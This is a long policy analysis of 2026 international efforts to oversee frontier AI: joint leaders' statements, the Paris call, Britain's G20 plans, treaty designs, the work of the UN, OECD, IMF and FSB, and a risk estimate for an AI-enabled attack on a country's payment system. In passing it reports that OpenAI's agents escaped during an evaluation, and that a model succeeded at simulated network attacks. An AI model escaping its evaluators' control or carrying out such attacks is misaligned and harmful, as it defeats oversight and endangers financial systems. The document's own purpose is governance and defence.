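On 21 September 2026, 22 leaders issued a joint statement organised by Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre. It was published in English as the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), the leaders asked companies for mandatory testing before deployment and for independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to set common standards, create a way to share reports of serious incidents, and explore a new UN institution. The United States, China, the UK and France did not sign.

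The statement has no legal force and sets no thresholds. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) reports that the leaders urged "binding" measures, but that word accurately describes only what they want others to adopt.

The UN Panel released its brief on the breach the same day. *20多国发联合声明 吁对前沿AI设具约束力安全措施*, a report in the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, says the Panel recommended several layers of protection, as in aviation and nuclear power, including limits on the tools that agents can use, records of their activity, and a way to cut them off. The leaders had similar concerns, but they can hardly have based their text on the brief, because 22 governments had cleared the text before the brief was published. They cited the incidents themselves, along with warnings from scientists and executives.

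Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, drew another lesson on the same day, blaming the breach on OpenAI's management rather than a group of AI agents. Eight days later, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. All three are ways of improving management, so the accord fits Bessent's diagnosis well. An auditor can check whether a company follows its own controls, but would also need the kind of technical evidence that testing institutes produce to judge whether those controls would contain a highly capable model.

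US and Chinese economic officials discussed a channel for AI concerns on 20 September, and The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that they pledged further talks on safety. Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that after the two presidents met, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November. China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement.

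This could become the most important of the autumn's agreements, given the two countries' lead in AI. It is also the hardest for outsiders to assess. A confidential channel may carry evidence that no company would publish, but Bengio's team and the UN Panel would not see that evidence and so could not use it.

### The Paris call of 9 November

French President Emmanuel Macron convened about 50 participants in Paris and by video on 9 November. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), which relays the Élysée's communiqué, lists leaders from eight other countries, the US treasury secretary, executives from seven AI companies, and Yoshua Bengio. The meeting ended with a declaration known as the Paris call.

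Signatories commit to developing a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with particular attention to cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. Each participant accepts responsibility according to its role. Signatories also agree to share information about serious incidents, and governments agree to offer whistleblowers confidential channels.

The Dutch government published the full text of the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) on Government.nl. The signatories' most concrete promise is to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. Reviewers badly need this because test results from different sources are hard to compare. But the signatories do not say who decides which results are sensitive.

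Developers also promise to be able to shut down models under their control, "including during training and internal use". This matters because OpenAI's agents escaped during an evaluation, before any public release. Developers make a weaker promise on independent evaluation, which they will support "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements. A company that already limits outsiders' access could therefore claim to comply without changing anything.

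The number of signatories depends on which copy one reads. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), posted on the day of the meeting, names six countries, ten companies and four civil society bodies. The Dutch copy, posted the next day, names nine countries and nine companies:

- **Countries on both lists:** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway
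- **Countries on the Dutch list only:** Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK
- **Companies on both lists:** Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia
- **Company on the Canadian list only:** Sakana AI

The often-repeated figure of seven companies refers to those whose executives took part in the meeting.

The wording also differs. The Canadian copy calls for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management, and the Dutch copy adds "verification". The addition could matter a great deal in later talks because it implies that somebody will check what companies report. Anyone quoting the call should give the date of the copy they used.

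Macron overstated the agreement when he wrote afterwards that he had secured commitments "from everyone", as translated in NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026). The US treasury secretary attended, but the United States did not sign. Neither did China, Google or Meta, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

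The call has no enforcement mechanism of its own. Libnanews (2026) notes that the Élysée's communiqué contains neither a timetable nor sanctions. Signatories promise to comply strictly with safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise, so the call can be only as strict as each country's rules. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could oversee models in different ways.

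The testing network that the signatories want to use offers some practical hope. *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, from the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, lists the United States as a member of the network and Britain as its coordinator. American testers could therefore help develop common methods even though their government did not join the call.

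### Britain's plans for the G20

The UK will hold the 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, told the UN in September that he would seek a single set of global principles and standards for AI, according to diena.lt's *JK pirmininkaujant G20 bus dirbama prie DI saugumo standartų*. *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) records that he repeated the plan to put AI at the top of the agenda when he joined Macron's meeting.

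In October, Britain renewed an agreement with Canada to work on compatible security standards, share information and explore coordinated evaluations, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership* (2026).

Burnham gave more detail to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out the four guardrails of his proposed "Manchester Compact". People must be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public must be able to trust that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors. The AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December. Burnham will chair a new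 cabinet committee on AI.

Burnham based his warning on an assessment in a letter from the institute. The letter, as quoted in HeadTopics' *UK PM Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, seeks G20 accord*, concluded that without a change of course, AI might improve faster than people's means of overseeing and controlling it. The institute added that it remained "highly uncertain". Burnham read that caveat to the committee, but in the quotation his office issued, he says only that the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point". Ministers will shorten a finding anyway, so a commissioner should agree in advance on a short version that keeps the uncertainty.

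The compact is politically difficult. enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of Politico's reporting, says that Burnham will need agreement from Washington and Beijing. British officials expect him to begin private talks rather than make a major move in Miami. The leaders' summit is not until November 2027, and Burnham has said that the world cannot wait that long. Publishing the institute's standards early is therefore sensible, since countries could adopt them without waiting for a G20 agreement.

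### What treaties ask of an assessment

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Ten parties signed that day, including the United States, the UK and the EU. The convention enters into force only after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members. Its main duties then bind only the parties that have ratified it, not those that have only signed. Before relying on the convention, a ministry should check its own country's status on the Council's treaty list.

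Article 16 requires each party to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must take account of how severe and likely the harm is, consider the views of people whose rights are at stake, and continue throughout a system's life. They must include documentation and, where appropriate, testing before first use. Parties must also consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. The Council has published HUDERIA, a voluntary method for such assessments.

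These duties concern particular systems in use, such as one that a welfare office buys to detect fraud. The convention does not set up a scientific panel or require a regular review of frontier AI. It applies fully to public authorities, but each government may deal with private companies in other ways. National defence is outside its scope, and parties need not apply it to national security. It also exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A breach during testing might fall under that exception, but a court would probably have to decide.

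Parties to the convention must report to its conference of the parties within two years of joining, and regularly after that. The conference can discuss new technology and recommend how to interpret the convention. The convention sets no common limit on AI that the parties could tighten in response to new evidence.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, sets deadlines for expert assessments. Article 6 requires its parties to assess their control measures at least every four years, using the latest scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. At least a year before each assessment, they must convene panels of experts and decide what the panels will examine. The panels must report within a year of being convened. Three panels now cover the science of the ozone layer, the effects of its loss, and the technology and economics of alternatives to the chemicals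 that deplete it.

Governments can then act on the findings quickly. If they want faster cuts in a chemical the treaty already controls, they can adopt an adjustment. They try for consensus first, but if that fails, they can pass it with a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of developing countries and a majority of all other countries. The adjustment binds every party six months after formal notice, without ratification. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that accept it.

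Governments used this procedure to tighten the limits on chlorofluorocarbons, the best-known ozone-depleting chemicals. In 1987 they agreed to halve their use of these chemicals by the end of the century. After the first round of assessments, they decided in 1990 to phase them out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for industrialised countries forward to 1996. They did so partly because of the science and partly because manufacturers were developing substitutes, and the scheduled reviews gave them a set time to act on both.

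Climate treaties connect science to decisions more loosely. Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments review their collective progress every five years using the best available science, which comes largely from the IPCC. Each country then sets its own next target, so a finding that the targets are too weak doesn't automatically change them.

| | AI summit declaration | Council of Europe convention | Paris Agreement | Montreal Protocol |
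|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | Whoever the host invites | Each party, system by system | Mainly the IPCC | Panels that the parties convene |
| When | When a report happens to be ready | Throughout a system's life | Before a stocktake every five years | At least every four years |
| What governments must do | Nothing | Manage and document risks | Let the results inform their next targets | Review the treaty's limits |
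| Can findings lead to tighter common limits? | No | No, as there are none | No, as countries set their own | Yes, by a vote that binds every party |

At a summit, governments can postpone any decision by noting a report. Parties to the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, must decide by a set date whether the current limits are still strict enough. They may keep the limits as they are, but everyone can see that they made that decision. The experts also know which question to answer, so their report is more useful to negotiators than a general survey.

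This would be hard to copy for AI because nobody has a unit for measuring how dangerous a model is, whereas governments can measure chemicals in tonnes and compare the damage each one does to the ozone layer. Computing power is the nearest substitute, and the EU already uses it, with a threshold of 10²⁵ operations that the European Commission can change as the technology develops. A treaty could schedule a similar review every year or two, since four years would be far too long at the present pace.

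### Three degrees of influence

A government's mention of a report is the weakest evidence that the report was influential, though commissioners often claim influence on that basis. Evidence that the report changed the wording of an agreement is stronger, and evidence that it changed what a government or company did is stronger still.

Even mentions of assessments are less common than one might expect. The Paris call cites the Seoul commitments, a G7 meeting, a UN Security Council meeting and the September leaders' statement, but no scientific assessment. The omission is striking because Bengio took part in the meeting and the Canadian list includes his non-profit, LawZero. Burnham's use of his institute's letter is a much clearer case of a leader citing an assessment.

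Showing that a report changed an agreement's wording requires either an earlier draft or a detail that could hardly have come from anywhere else. At UN climate talks in 2018, for example, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait would not let the conference "welcome" an IPCC report on 1.5°C of warming, so the final text welcomed its "timely completion" instead. In 2023, governments agreed a text recognising the need to cut emissions by 43 per cent from 2019 levels by 2030. This figure came directly from the IPCC, although no country had to adopt it as its own target.

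The evidence for AI is much thinner. The ministers at Seoul named risks that Bengio's interim report also covered, but the British discussion paper had raised the same concerns before Bletchley. Participants in the July discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise saw growing agreement between international meetings and partly credited the International AI Safety Report and the UN Panel. They follow these talks closely, so their view deserves some weight, but they spoke anonymously and did not point to a particular sentence. The September leaders' statement suggests that a real breach moved governments more than the two reports that had warned about such behaviour.

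Model tests have the best record of changing conduct. Developers have fixed vulnerabilities that the AI Security Institute found before release, and the British government wrote to business leaders after the institute tested Mythos Preview. It is much harder to name a law or a cancelled release that resulted from one of the international synthesis reports. Anthropic and OpenAI published their safety frameworks in 2023, before Bengio's team had published anything, so the reports did not start that practice. Many other companies' frameworks appeared after the Seoul summit, which probably spread it.

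The clearest case of a commissioned AI review shaping a law comes from California. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill and asked a group of experts for advice. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended more transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the vetoed bill, revised a new bill to reflect the report, and Newsom signed it in September 2025.

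Unlike Bengio's team and the UN Panel, the Californian experts were free to recommend policies, and a legislator with an unfinished bill was waiting for their advice. A government that pays for its own policy paper on the international reports should likewise have it ready while ministers are still drafting their bill.

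## Dividing the work among the UN, the IMF and other bodies

The Californian experts advised the state's governor on one kind of law. Internationally, at least six bodies or groups of bodies study advanced AI for overlapping sets of governments, and nobody planned how they would divide the work.

### Who covers what

| Body | Subject | Evidence it gathers itself | What it needs from others |
|---|---|---|---|
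| UN Scientific Panel | Opportunities, risks and impacts of civilian AI | None; it reviews existing research | Test results and company data |
| International AI Safety Report | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI | None; it reviews existing research | Test results and company data |
| Testing institutes | What particular models can do | Test results | Access to models, and details of the systems an attacker would target |
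| OECD | AI policy, incidents and company reporting | Companies' reports and news of incidents | Independent tests |
| IMF | Growth, jobs, public finances and financial stability | Members' economic and financial data | Estimates of what models can do |
| Financial Stability Board | Dangers that spread through the financial system | Information from financial authorities | Estimates of what models can do |

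The G20 created the Financial Stability Board (FSB) in 2009, after the global financial crisis, to coordinate the authorities that oversee banks and markets. According to the FSB (2026), it brings together authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions and consults about 70 others through regional groups. Its chair is Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England. In *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, published on 31 August 2026, Bailey (2026) warned about frontier AI and called its effect on cyber risk the most immediate concern. Valori's Italian article *L’intelligenza artificiale di frontiera è il rischio più immediato per la finanza* notes that no FSB chair had previously ranked this danger above government debt and private credit.

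The FSB's *Reports to the G20* lists 12 sound practices for financial institutions that adopt AI. These practices cover an institution's own use of AI, so a bank could follow all 12 and still lose its data to an attacker with a better model.

The OECD's most useful contribution is a common way of recording AI incidents and company practices. It classifies incidents and runs the framework through which companies report on their compliance with a voluntary G7 code. Tanner and colleagues note that the framework was updated in May 2026 but that the G7 leaders did not mention it in their texts the next month. The number of entries in the OECD's incident monitor is weaker evidence of danger, because the entries include warnings as well as accidents. For example, the entry *IMF Warns of AI-Driven Cybersecurity Risks to Global Financial System* (2026), which has an AI-generated summary, records a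 warning by Kristalina Georgieva as a possible hazard.

The largest overlap is between the UN Panel and the International AI Safety Report. Both cover cyberattacks, biological misuse, jobs and the loss of human autonomy, and Yoshua Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the Panel. He narrowed the Safety Report in 2026, but specialists still read much of the same literature for both.

The most serious gap is between finance and model testing. The IMF and the FSB both warn that AI could help attackers damage the financial system, but neither tests models. Military AI is another gap. The UN Panel is not allowed to study it, and none of the other bodies conducts an international review of it.

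### The links that exist

The UN, the OECD and the EU each have a nominee on the advisory panel for the Safety Report. The OECD also supplied the report's scenarios for 2030. The IMF belongs to the FSB, whose secretariat is based at the Bank for International Settlements in Basel. A 1947 agreement makes the IMF a specialised agency of the UN but requires it to function independently, so the General Assembly cannot order it to take on AI work.

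No published agreement appears to connect the UN Panel with the Safety Report, or either of them with the FSB. The bodies rely on people who hold several posts to link them, and these links can disappear when someone retires. Bailey's two jobs are useful in the same way, because he hears about British banks' defences in one and can raise the subject with 23 other jurisdictions in the other.

A shared vocabulary may help governments cooperate more than a formal agreement would. In the July discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, participants said that Chinese AI law uses the Safety Report's categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk. Officials who use the same categories can compare incidents without belonging to the same organisation.

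### One UN panel

The simplest proposal is for the UN to do all the scientific work. Every government would receive the same report, and poor countries would not have to choose between rival accounts. Pouget and colleagues opposed this plan but conceded that a UN-led scientific report would probably be the best option if the world could have only one.

Pouget and colleagues doubted that the UN could match the technical depth of a specialised review, because it would have to cover many subjects and had no secretariat as knowledgeable as the UK institute. They also examined a precedent, the UN committee on the effects of atomic radiation. The General Assembly appoints that committee, and governments comment on its drafts without approving them. They thought the arrangement worked partly because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee stays away from economic benefits and safety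 standards.

The General Assembly nevertheless gave its AI Panel a similar design, with even less government involvement in drafts. The Panel lacks both of the radiation committee's advantages because AI changes monthly and the Panel has to cover AI's benefits. It is the only scientific review of AI with a mandate from the General Assembly, but it has not replaced the other reviews. The United States voted against appointing its members.

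### Two separate reports

In August 2024, Pouget and colleagues proposed two reports. Governments would help to write a broad UN report over several years, much as they do in climate science. Independent scientists would write a narrower report on advanced AI at least once a year, and it would be permanently based outside the UN. This split would let the UN win governments' acceptance while the scientists kept up with the technology.

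They assessed three possible hosts for the annual report:

| Host | Competence | Independence | Resistance to political disputes | Global inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of testing institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| International Science Council | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

The International Science Council is a non-governmental organisation that coordinates scientific bodies around the world. Much of its funding is tied to individual projects, which could make an annual report hard to sustain. The OECD has long experience producing yearly technical reports, but it has only 38 members, and China could not easily join as an equal.

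The ratings were provisional, and the one for the network of institutes now looks too high. Pouget and colleagues expected few dramatic disagreements in the network because its members were friendly and did technical work. Two years later, the White House reportedly asked American developers to withhold new models from British testers.

Only half of the scheme exists. The annual report is still produced under the temporary British arrangement, which Pouget and colleagues wanted to keep only until a permanent host was ready. The UN chose an annual report by independent scientists instead of a slower one that governments approve. As a result, there are two fast scientific reviews but no report whose text governments have approved.

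The main weakness of the scheme is that the two reports can contradict each other, and governments will quote whichever suits them. Pouget and colleagues suggested a memorandum in which the UN formally asks for the annual report as an input to its own, while each side keeps control of its findings. This would still help, because the Panel could cite the Safety Report on frontier risks, explain any disagreement, and spend the time saved on subjects such as education and minority languages.

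### An agreement among the leading AI states

An understanding between the United States and China would cover most frontier models without needing the consent of 191 other governments. The two countries could also exchange warnings too sensitive for a public report. In July, participants in the discussion doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much unless the two countries cooperated on specific problems, such as incidents with open-weight models and the reporting of systemic risks in finance.

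The two governments announced their AI dialogue and incident channel in September. Secrecy makes it easier for them to talk, but it also means a third country learns about a dangerous model only if one of them shares the warning.

Washington also leads a wider group called Pax Silica, which aims to secure supplies of chips, minerals and AI. Tanner and colleagues count 24 signatories after its June summit. The group does not replace a safety review. Several participants in the July discussion could not tell what it offered, since it had no public framework, and many signatories wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to American models. A small state should ask for written assurance of that access, including access for its testers.

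### China's new organisation

Premier Li Qiang of China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). It will be based in Shanghai and aims to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". The founders include China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan.

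Its appeal to poorer countries is easy to understand, since Xi Jinping offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). António Guterres attended the signing. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him calling the organisation a "natural development" of an initiative that Xi launched in 2023. Xinhua is Chinese state media and had a strong incentive to present the event favourably in both its reports.

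Participants in the July discussion took a much less favourable view of the organisation. They said it had no Western members and few African ones, and described it as more an exercise in appearances than a source of clear commitments. The remark about Africa needs qualifying, because Arab48's *بقيادة صينية* (2026) counts 10 African states among the founders, more than a third of the membership but under a fifth of Africa's countries.

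The organisation's published aims do not include testing models or reviewing evidence, which is the bigger problem for a government commissioning an assessment. It is also unclear whether the founding agreement has entered into force. The organisation could become useful if it pays for testers in member states and lets them publish results about Chinese models as freely as results about American ones. Until then, a government can accept the training and get its safety evidence elsewhere.

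### A stability board for AI

In 2023 Ian Bremmer, a political scientist, and Mustafa Suleyman, an AI entrepreneur, proposed a "Geotechnology Stability Board" modelled on the Financial Stability Board (FSB). This model is attractive because it needs no new treaty. National regulators keep their powers, agree on standards and check one another's progress. Such a board could move faster than the UN and include China, which already belongs to the FSB.

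The Financial Stability Board coordinates regulators that already exist, since every member jurisdiction has a central bank or supervisor that can give orders to banks. Hindustan Times' *G20 Warned Of Growing Threat to Financial Stability* quotes the board's chair, Andrew Bailey, as writing that many jurisdictions lack the protocols to manage the development and release of frontier models. A similar board for AI would therefore have few regulators to coordinate until more countries pass laws and hire staff.

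A body modelled on the IMF would have more authority. It could have nearly universal membership, its own experts and a treaty that obliges members to accept regular reviews. However, negotiating the treaty would take years. Part of the IMF's influence also comes from its loans, so an AI body would need something comparable to offer, perhaps access to computing power or models, which the countries that control them would have to supply.

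Neither proposal has produced a new institution, but the existing FSB has expanded its work on AI. Some of its members outside the United States worried about Anthropic's model Mythos because few organisations in their countries could use it, according to Retail Banker International. UC Today's *Anthropic to Brief Central Banks as Mythos Triggers Financial Security Fears*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic agreed to brief finance ministries and central banks after a request from Bailey. In October, Bailey told the G20 that the safe use of AI in finance would be very prominent on the FSB's agenda for 2027, according to ABC Color's *El supervisor mundial alerta al G20 de la volatilidad en los bonos* (2026). Working through the FSB is the quickest way forward for banks, but it does nothing for hospitals or power grids.

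### Could an AI-enabled attack halt a country's payments?

Suppose criminals use an advanced AI model to attack the operator that settles payments between a country's banks. Cards stop working, employers cannot pay wages, and nobody is sure which transfers went through. A finance minister who wants to know how likely this is and how bad it would be needs answers from several bodies.

| Part of the question | Body with the mandate | What it knows | What it lacks |
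|---|---|---|---|
| Can a model carry out the attack? | Testing institute | How models perform on simulated networks | The design of the real payment system |
| Would the defences stop it? | Central bank and bank supervisors | Inspections, recovery plans and shared suppliers | Details of the model's methods |
| What would it cost? | Finance ministry and central bank, with IMF help | Payment flows, bank balance sheets and tax revenue | A realistic length for the outage |
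| Who coordinates abroad? | FSB for financial authorities, national cyber agencies for the attack | Contacts in other countries | Any power over the model's developer |

The evidence on capability is worrying but incomplete. Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts, with no active defenders. According to the IMF's *financial stability risks mount as artificial intelligence fuels cyberattacks* (2026), attackers find closed, specialised financial software harder to target than open-source software, but this protection is expected to erode quickly. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) notes that payment systems depend on long chains of both kinds of software and on outside suppliers. Attackers may therefore not need to break the specialised software.

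The minister's adviser can combine the first two answers in a rough calculation:

chance that one attempt halts payments = a × b × c

Here a is the chance that the model completes the attack on an undefended network, b is the chance that such an attack also gets past the real defences, and c is the chance that the backup system then fails. The simulated result gives 0.3 for a, although the simulation used a company network as a stand-in for a payment operator. If, for illustration, b is 0.1 and c is 0.25, the chance that all three happen is 0.0075, or about one attempt in 130.

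As a varies across its 95 per cent interval, from 11 to 60 per cent, the answer ranges from about 0.3 to 1.5 per cent. But if the supervisors can say only that b is between 0.01 and 0.5, the answer ranges from under 0.1 to almost 4 per cent, even with a held at 0.3. In this example, the government would learn more from testing its own payment operator thoroughly than from getting a more precise score for the model.

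The cost depends mainly on how long the outage lasts. A country with a yearly output of $500 billion produces about $1.4 billion a day. If the outage cuts output by a fifth for five days, the country loses one day's output. If people later make half of the postponed purchases, the final loss is about $0.7 billion, which is serious but bearable for an economy of that size.

The same arithmetic is useless for a longer crisis, because people who distrust their account balances will try to withdraw their money. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* (Martin, 2026) describes a scenario from Britain's National Risk Register in which attackers overwrite the data on financial infrastructure. Restoring systems could take years, and widespread withdrawals could threaten financial stability. Bailey wants institutions to be able to rebuild critical systems from "bare metal", meaning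 from machines with nothing installed. The time this takes in a full rehearsal is probably the most important number in the assessment for the minister.

An AI-enabled attack could plausibly halt a country's payments, but no public test has shown a model doing this against a defended system. Martin also reported in September that widespread attacks using the flaws companies were then patching had not yet appeared.

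### Where the test results would get stuck

The calculation treats a and b as independent, but they depend on each other. Defences that stop most human attackers may fail against a model that tries thousands of routes at once. The supervisor therefore needs the confidential record of how the model attacked, including the flaws it used, as well as its score. Several bodies would have to handle that record.

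Outside the EU, testers usually need the developer's consent to access a model, and the developer's home government can interfere. Seers (2026) reports in *AI cyber risk now top concern for global financial system, warns FSB* that the US administration at one point restricted Mythos to American nationals. Under such a restriction, a foreign institute could not test the model and would have no results to pass on.

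Within one country, information should pass easily from the testers to the financial authorities, but officials may not have arranged for this. A US executive order of June 2026 offers the government up to 30 days of voluntary access to important models before release, and puts the Treasury among the agencies in charge. This gives a finance ministry an unusually direct link to frontier models. However, Tanner and colleagues found that the order doesn't mention testing, and that it is unclear whether this access will connect with the work of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

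Banks need warnings from the authorities early enough to repair their systems, but each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. In April, senior European executives at a bank and a financial infrastructure group said they had not yet been able to test Mythos, according to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026). Punchbowl News reports that four US regulators told a congressman they could not disclose which banks had the model, or how many. Keeping this information from the public is reasonable, but a foreign supervisor whose banks use the same supplier would want to know it.

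Officials outside the United States feared in April that they would receive less information about Mythos than their American counterparts, according to PYMNTS's *Global Finance Chiefs Call for Mythos Information Sharing*. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) can bring supervisors together, but it cannot make a government release secret material. Many countries are not FSB members and may hear of a flaw only after attackers have used it. Nearly all of them are members of the IMF, but its economists need a scenario describing the outage an attack could cause rather than instructions for carrying out the attack.

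The testers also need to know how the payment operator works to build a realistic simulation, but the operator will hesitate to hand over a description of its weaknesses. The best solution is to run the test inside the central bank, with security-cleared staff from the testing institute, so that neither the description nor the record of the simulated attack leaves the building.

Supervisors can also lose evidence of their own. *Wall Street Watchdogs Pause Some Cyber Exams After Mythos Shock* (Noonan, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports that in May the American authorities paused some cyber examinations of the largest banks to give them time to strengthen their systems. The banks probably needed the time, but the regulators lost some of their knowledge of the banks' defences just as the threat of attack was rising. The European Central Bank instead asked banks for a plan of action by 31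 October. A written plan takes a bank less time than an examination, but it doesn't show whether the defences work.

Pouget and colleagues proposed trusted intermediaries that would receive companies' data, remove sensitive details and pass on the rest. For payments, a central bank could act as the intermediary and prepare three versions of each result. Cleared technical staff would see the full attack record. Foreign supervisors and affected suppliers would get a description of the flaw, the repair and a deadline. The IMF and the public would get the likely length of an outage and the level of confidence in that estimate. The countries involved should agree in advance who may release each version, and rehearse the release with a made-up flaw, because their lawyers will not settle this within hours of a real attack.
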